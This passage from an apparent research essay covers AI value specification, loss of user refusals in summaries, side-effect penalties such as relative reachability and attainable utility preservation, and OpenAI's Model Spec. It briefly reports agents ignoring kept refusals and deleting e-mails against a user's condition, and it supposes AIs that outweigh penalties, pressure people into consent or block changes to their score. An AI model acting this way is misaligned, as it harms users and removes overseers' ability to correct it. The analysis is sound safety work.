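The theorem explains why refusals get zero units, but not how bad that is. If the true value were the number of units stored, every division would be worth 12 and leaving out refusals would lose no value. If it were the cube root of the three amounts multiplied together, a record without refusals would be worthless. The square roots are a guess between these extremes. Storage can't go below zero, so the stronger result about unlimited harm does not apply here.

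Real records differ from the model in two ways. First, the theorem is about competition for something scarce, but the summary of the e-mail session probably didn't lose a seven-word condition for lack of space. Even with plenty of room, a system can drop a fact that earns no credit without lowering its score. Second, real attributes often come together. If the assistant stores Maria's opinions in her own words, it also stores some of her style and many of her refusals, even if the score covers only opinions.

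### Changing the score as losses appear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies, one of which is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but the AI has to avoid affecting a probably large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for people to keep changing the score. They look at the current state, work out which attributes would add the most value if increased slightly, and put those into the score for a while. This can guarantee steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Under the model's assumptions, combining the two remedies produces a process that approaches the best possible state.

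Suppose the assistant has given 6 units to style, 5 to opinions and 1 to refusals, for a value of 5.7. An extra unit would add the most value for refusals and the least for style, so Maria puts those two into the score and tells the assistant to leave opinions alone. The assistant splits their 7 units evenly, which raises the value to 5.98. Next she pairs opinions with style, which gives each of them 4.25 units and leaves refusals at 3.5. Further rounds bring all three closer to 4.

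This works because the assistant can always get back what it gave up, which is often impossible with real records. If the software has deleted the conversation in which Maria said no, a better score will not recover it. So any method that relies on correcting the score later also needs a rule about what the system may destroy in the meantime.

### Five rules against loss

The cases suggest five rules that a value specification could contain, though none of the studies tested them as a set.

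1. A record must reach a stated level of accuracy for every person or group in it.
2. A record must keep people's refusals and conditions in their own words.
3. A system must mark any detail it has invented.
4. Nobody may delete an original until someone has tested the record made from it.
5. No record may replace a living person without that person's consent.

A minimum level of accuracy for each group can require little extra storage. In the housing register, holding errors to 1% in each group instead of 1% overall took fewer than five extra bits per hundred residents. Photographs would take more work, because most have no labels for skin or hair type and someone would have to add them. The main difficulty is still choosing the groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible groups, so among 100 residents most groups would be empty and many of the others would contain one person.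 Balanced justified representation avoids naming groups, but it protects only fairly large ones. A minimum is therefore most useful for a few needs that people already know are important, such as step-free access.

Refusals should have their own rule because a system that loses one tends to assume the opposite. If Maria's twin lacks her opinion about a bus lane, it substitutes a typical one, which may well be right, but an agent that loses her instruction to wait may proceed as though she had given permission. Refusals are also usually short, and in the compaction experiments a separate list preserved at least 90% of users' constraints. The list has to record withdrawals too, or an old refusal will block something Maria now wants. Some process also has to recognise indirect refusals, such as "I'd rather nobody rang my brother".

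The best objection to the rule is that an agent may disobey a user's refusal even when it has kept that refusal, as some agents did in the inbox experiment. For actions that could do serious harm, the rule also needs software that blocks the action until the user approves it.

Marking invented detail would have helped the readers of the scanned building plan. Marking it in a face is harder, because a decoder generates every pixel and has no list of the ones it made up. One possible method is to decode the same file several times with different random choices. If the skin is light in some versions and dark in others while the nose stays the same, the file probably determines the nose's shape but not the skin's colour. This method would miss any detail the decoder always fills in the same way, such as a typical skin tone it gives everybody.

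Accurate labels can also fail, as the Pelkey video showed, so a specification may have to forbid the invention altogether for some uses. A sentencing hearing is a good candidate, as is any setting where the reader is about to act on what a particular person supposedly said.

Keeping originals protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw. The council's archive could recover the manager's change from "hit" to "argued with" only because it still had the Word file. But keeping originals takes storage and, for records of people, gives others longer to steal or misuse them. It is also unclear when testing is complete, so an archive could keep everything forever out of caution or delete everything after a single easy test. A specification could set a deletion date and require a check by someone who did not design the record, which would at least prevent such careless deletion.

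Under the rule about replacement, a council that wants to know what Maria thinks of a rent cap shouldn't count her twin's answer as hers unless she has agreed. In the brain-scan scenario, the same rule would stop an AI from treating a scan of someone as a reason to care less about killing them. A general prohibition on killing would still be needed, because an AI that froze the Earth without scanning anyone would have replaced no one.

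Consent is the weak point. An AI that controls someone's circumstances can obtain consent by making every alternative worse, as with the cramped shelter. The rule could require that refusing leaves people no worse off than if the AI had never made the offer. That helps against pressure, but not with an unconscious patient who can't consent and will die within the hour, and whom only a scan could save. Under a strict reading, the patient would be left to die. People could leave instructions in advance for some of these cases, though most have never considered the question.

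The rules can also conflict. If Maria asks an assistant to forget her bankruptcy, deleting the conversation would break the rule about keeping originals. Her request should normally take priority, since the rule exists partly for her benefit. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the father in the 1992 assessment, whose request would also erase evidence about his son. A specification has to rank its rules, and the ranking may need to depend on how many people the record describes.

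### Penalties for changes that are hard to undo

Some researchers have tried to avoid lists of what must survive by penalising changes that an AI can't reverse. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state s from the current state s̃ is

R(s̃; s) = max E[γᴺ].

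N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from s̃ to s, γ is a number slightly below 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the AI could do. If the AI can't reach s, the reachability is 0. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains that the method compares reachability with a baseline state. The baseline could be the state that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing.

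Suppose γ is 0.9 and an assistant deletes Maria's letters. If it can restore them from a backup in two steps, the reachability of a world with the letters is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 1 if it had left them alone. If there is no backup, the reachability is 0, so the penalty for deleting them is much larger.

Turner and colleagues introduced a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks some extra goals, and the AI pays a penalty if an action changes how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

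penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The software divides the penalty by the total of the baseline values, multiplies it by a number λ that sets how cautious the AI should be, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

For example, an assistant has to tidy an inbox, and its extra goals are to find an old receipt and to free disk space. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on finding the receipt and 5 on freeing disk space.

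| Action | Task reward | Find a receipt | Free disk space | Penalty | Reward minus penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the e-mails | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 1/15 | 0.83 |
| Delete the e-mails | 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 13/15 | 0.13 |

The assistant archives the e-mails, although deleting them would earn a slightly higher task reward. Gaining disk space also adds to the penalty, because the formula counts increases as well as decreases.

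Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in simple test environments, even randomly chosen extra goals led AI systems to avoid side effects while still doing their main task. Nobody had to specify what counted as a side effect. This result is appealing given the archivists' difficulties with lists, but an inbox or a society is much more complicated than those environments.

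Overman and Bayati identify three practical problems with the method: it requires calculating the best the AI could do on every extra goal, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their successor method uses scores from several overseers instead of the extra goals, and adjusts λ according to how often something goes wrong.

These penalties have a more serious weakness when a person is at risk, because both older methods measure what the AI could still do. An AI that could rebuild Maria from a scan could still reach a world with someone very like her in it, so destroying her body might attract only a small penalty. The penalty therefore protects people less as the AI gets better at rebuilding them. It matters a great deal whether the rebuilt person counts as Maria, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. One version of reachability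 in the 2018 paper gives partial credit for getting close to the original state, using a distance δ, so the designer still has to supply a distortion measure. If δ is zero between Maria and her upload, the AI gets full credit for restoring her.

An AI can also decide to accept a penalty, because with a fixed λ, a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty. The AI that counted each death as a loss but gave the stars more weight had the same problem. No reward can outweigh a strict prohibition, but the prohibition needs careful limits. If it covered even tiny risks to life, the AI could hardly do anything, because almost any action slightly changes somebody's chance of dying.

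Finally, people sometimes want a change that nobody can undo. When Maria asks an assistant to delete something, the assistant hasn't done what she asked if it can still reverse the deletion.

### Where the comparison with archives fails

The archivists' experience is useful for deciding what a record is for, writing down what it must keep and documenting what someone has changed. But archives are a poor guide to what people may do with the original. An archive that has made and tested a good copy can destroy the old file without wronging it, because a file has no interests, though historians or the people the file describes may lose something. When the original is Maria, destroying her is the main harm, however good the copy is.

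A file also can't object, so an archivist who wonders whether a change of font matters has to guess or ask a reader. An assistant that may have misunderstood Maria can ask her. Developers who keep records of living people therefore have less excuse for guessing than archivists do. Unlike an archivist handling a file, they also have a duty to accept a person's objections.

Time also affects the cases differently. The 1992 assessment should still read as it did in 1992, and any later change counts against its authenticity. But Maria may change her mind about the death penalty, become a landlord or stop going to Mass, so a perfect record of her views at 40, left unaltered, could badly misrepresent her at 50. An archive can date such a record and leave it alone, but an assistant that acts for her needs to know what she wants now.

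Uploads also differ from files when there are extra copies. Archives often keep several copies of a file in different places, since any of them will do if the others are lost. Two running uploads of Maria would be two people who each remembered her life and might want different things. Deleting a spare file that is no longer needed is routine, but deleting a spare upload could be killing someone if the upload has experiences.

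### What OpenAI has written down

Parts of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, come close to the rules about refusals and originals. It requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope of autonomy, meaning what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The platform should store this scope in structured fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and further details in free text. Any other agents helping with the task must work under the same scope and respect a request to stop.

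A stored scope would have helped the agent that deleted ten e-mails, because the user's condition would have been kept outside the summary. The same document also tells a model to minimise irreversible side effects and to consider making a backup before a step it can't undo. In one of its examples, a user asks for help deleting old promotional e-mails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead.

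The 2025 version is less protective of the conversation itself. It says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations with a method that "prioritizes the newest and most relevant information", and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. That passage does not require a user's restrictions to survive. Prioritizing new material could put those restrictions at risk, since in the compaction experiments, constraints in a user's first message were the least likely to survive.

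OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec describes how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that models should remain correctable and not get around human oversight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends on this, because people can't repair a score if the AI prevents them from changing it.

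Guidance on using a memory does not make the memory accurate. A model could interpret its notes about Maria carefully and still act against her wishes if the software had already dropped her refusal. A rule for faithful summaries would have to apply when the notes are written. It might also have to appear outside the Spec, because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as covering the model and not the entire product, and gives memory as an example of a product feature.

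According to the same post, OpenAI writes rules rather than relying on a capable model to work out good behaviour from a few broad goals because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make, and because people can debate a written rule. OpenAI also tries to test as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so writing down a rule makes it more likely that someone will check for violations. But the company doesn't think rules can cover everything, and it says models will increasingly need to keep track of what a user intends over time. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

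A rule for summaries could be short: "When you replace part of a conversation with a summary, keep every limit the user has set, in the user's own words, with any later change to it." Its examples would matter as much as its wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

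A more useful example would be a user who tells an agent on Monday not to publish a website without asking. By Wednesday the user is tired of questions and writes, "Just get the site finished." It isn't clear whether this withdraws Monday's condition. When a model is unsure whether the user has changed the subject, the 2025 Spec advises it to assume, where plausible, that earlier context still applies. On that advice, the agent should finish the site and ask once more before publishing it. It can follow the advice only if Monday's sentence is still in the summary.
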